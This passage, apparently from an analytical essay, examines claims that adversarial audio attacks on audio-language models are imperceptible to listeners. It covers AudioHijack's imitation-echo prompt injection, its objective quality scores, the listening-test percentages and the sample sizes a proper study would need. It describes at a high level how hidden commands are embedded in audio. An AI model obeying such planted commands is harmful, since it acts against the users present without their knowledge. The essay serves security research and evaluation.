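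Neither 55.6% nor 10.37% of 200 people is a whole number. The percentages must therefore be shares of answers or of a subset of the participants, and their precision depends on how many different songs and listeners they are based on.

The 55.6% figure is an improvement as a measure of noticing, but it also means that 44.4% of the answers were something other than normal. To interpret it, we need to know what share of unmodified songs the same people would call normal, which neither the abstract nor the slides give.

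The slides restate the result as 55.6% of participants being unable to distinguish the altered clips from benign music. This claim is stronger than the original result, because a listener who calls one clip normal might still be able to tell it from another. The result also doesn't show how much attention mattered. Music that masks more makes the perturbation both harder to hear and easier to ignore, and separating these effects would require a comparison test on the same clips.

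### A claim of imperceptibility without listeners

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* presents AudioHijack, an attack that borrows the imitation echo from Chen and colleagues. Its developers reason that the user is present during the attack, so the altered audio must be "perceptually indistinguishable from its benign counterpart". They ran no listening test, and their ethics statement says that no experiment involved human subjects.

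The claim rests on automatic measures. For speech, the SNR was 29.27 dB, PESQ was 3.16 and STOI was 0.92, all measured against a copy of the recording with ordinary room echo. A rival method with an L2 penalty had a PESQ of 2.23, so the imitation echo probably sounds better. But a PESQ score near 3 predicts that listeners will hear a difference even from the echoing copy. The developers also sent their files straight to the models, and the measurements do not cover what a loudspeaker would add.

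The news site CyberInsider reported that such commands work "without users hearing anything unusual", but nobody had asked users what they heard. The nearest evidence is the listening test for the original imitation echo. People who had been warned did better than chance in that test, and that attack had simpler targets. AudioHijack's developers have published sample recordings, so readers can listen for themselves.

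### How far an unwarned listener can settle the question

Answers from unprepared listeners are more relevant than direct comparisons for judging how dangerous a particular attack is. A preference for the original when people hear both versions is weak evidence that a shopper would notice the altered audio.

Those answers also depend on the setting, however. Someone who misses a crackle in background music may catch it in a quiet room, on the third hearing, or after a colleague mentions it. The number of people present matters too. If each listener independently had a 55.6% chance of finding a clip normal, five people in a room would all find it normal only about 5% of the time. The real figure would be higher because people's reactions to the same clip are correlated, but an attack broadcast to a crowd still has to go unnoticed by its most attentive member. Even listeners who find a clip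 odd may not recognise it as an attack.

Most of the tests also gave people some warning, if only through the wording of the questions. *PhantomSound* came closer to real conditions by giving volunteers something else to do, but they still knew they were in an experiment about sounds.

A better test would play the clip while people did an unrelated task, then ask what they remembered, with a second group hearing the unaltered version. Each person could take part only once, so the test would need many participants. An 80% chance of distinguishing a 23% rate of reports from a 19% rate, in a one-tailed test at the 5% level, would require about 1,300 people in each group. Even identical results would show only that people didn't notice the perturbation in that setting, not that it was inaudible.
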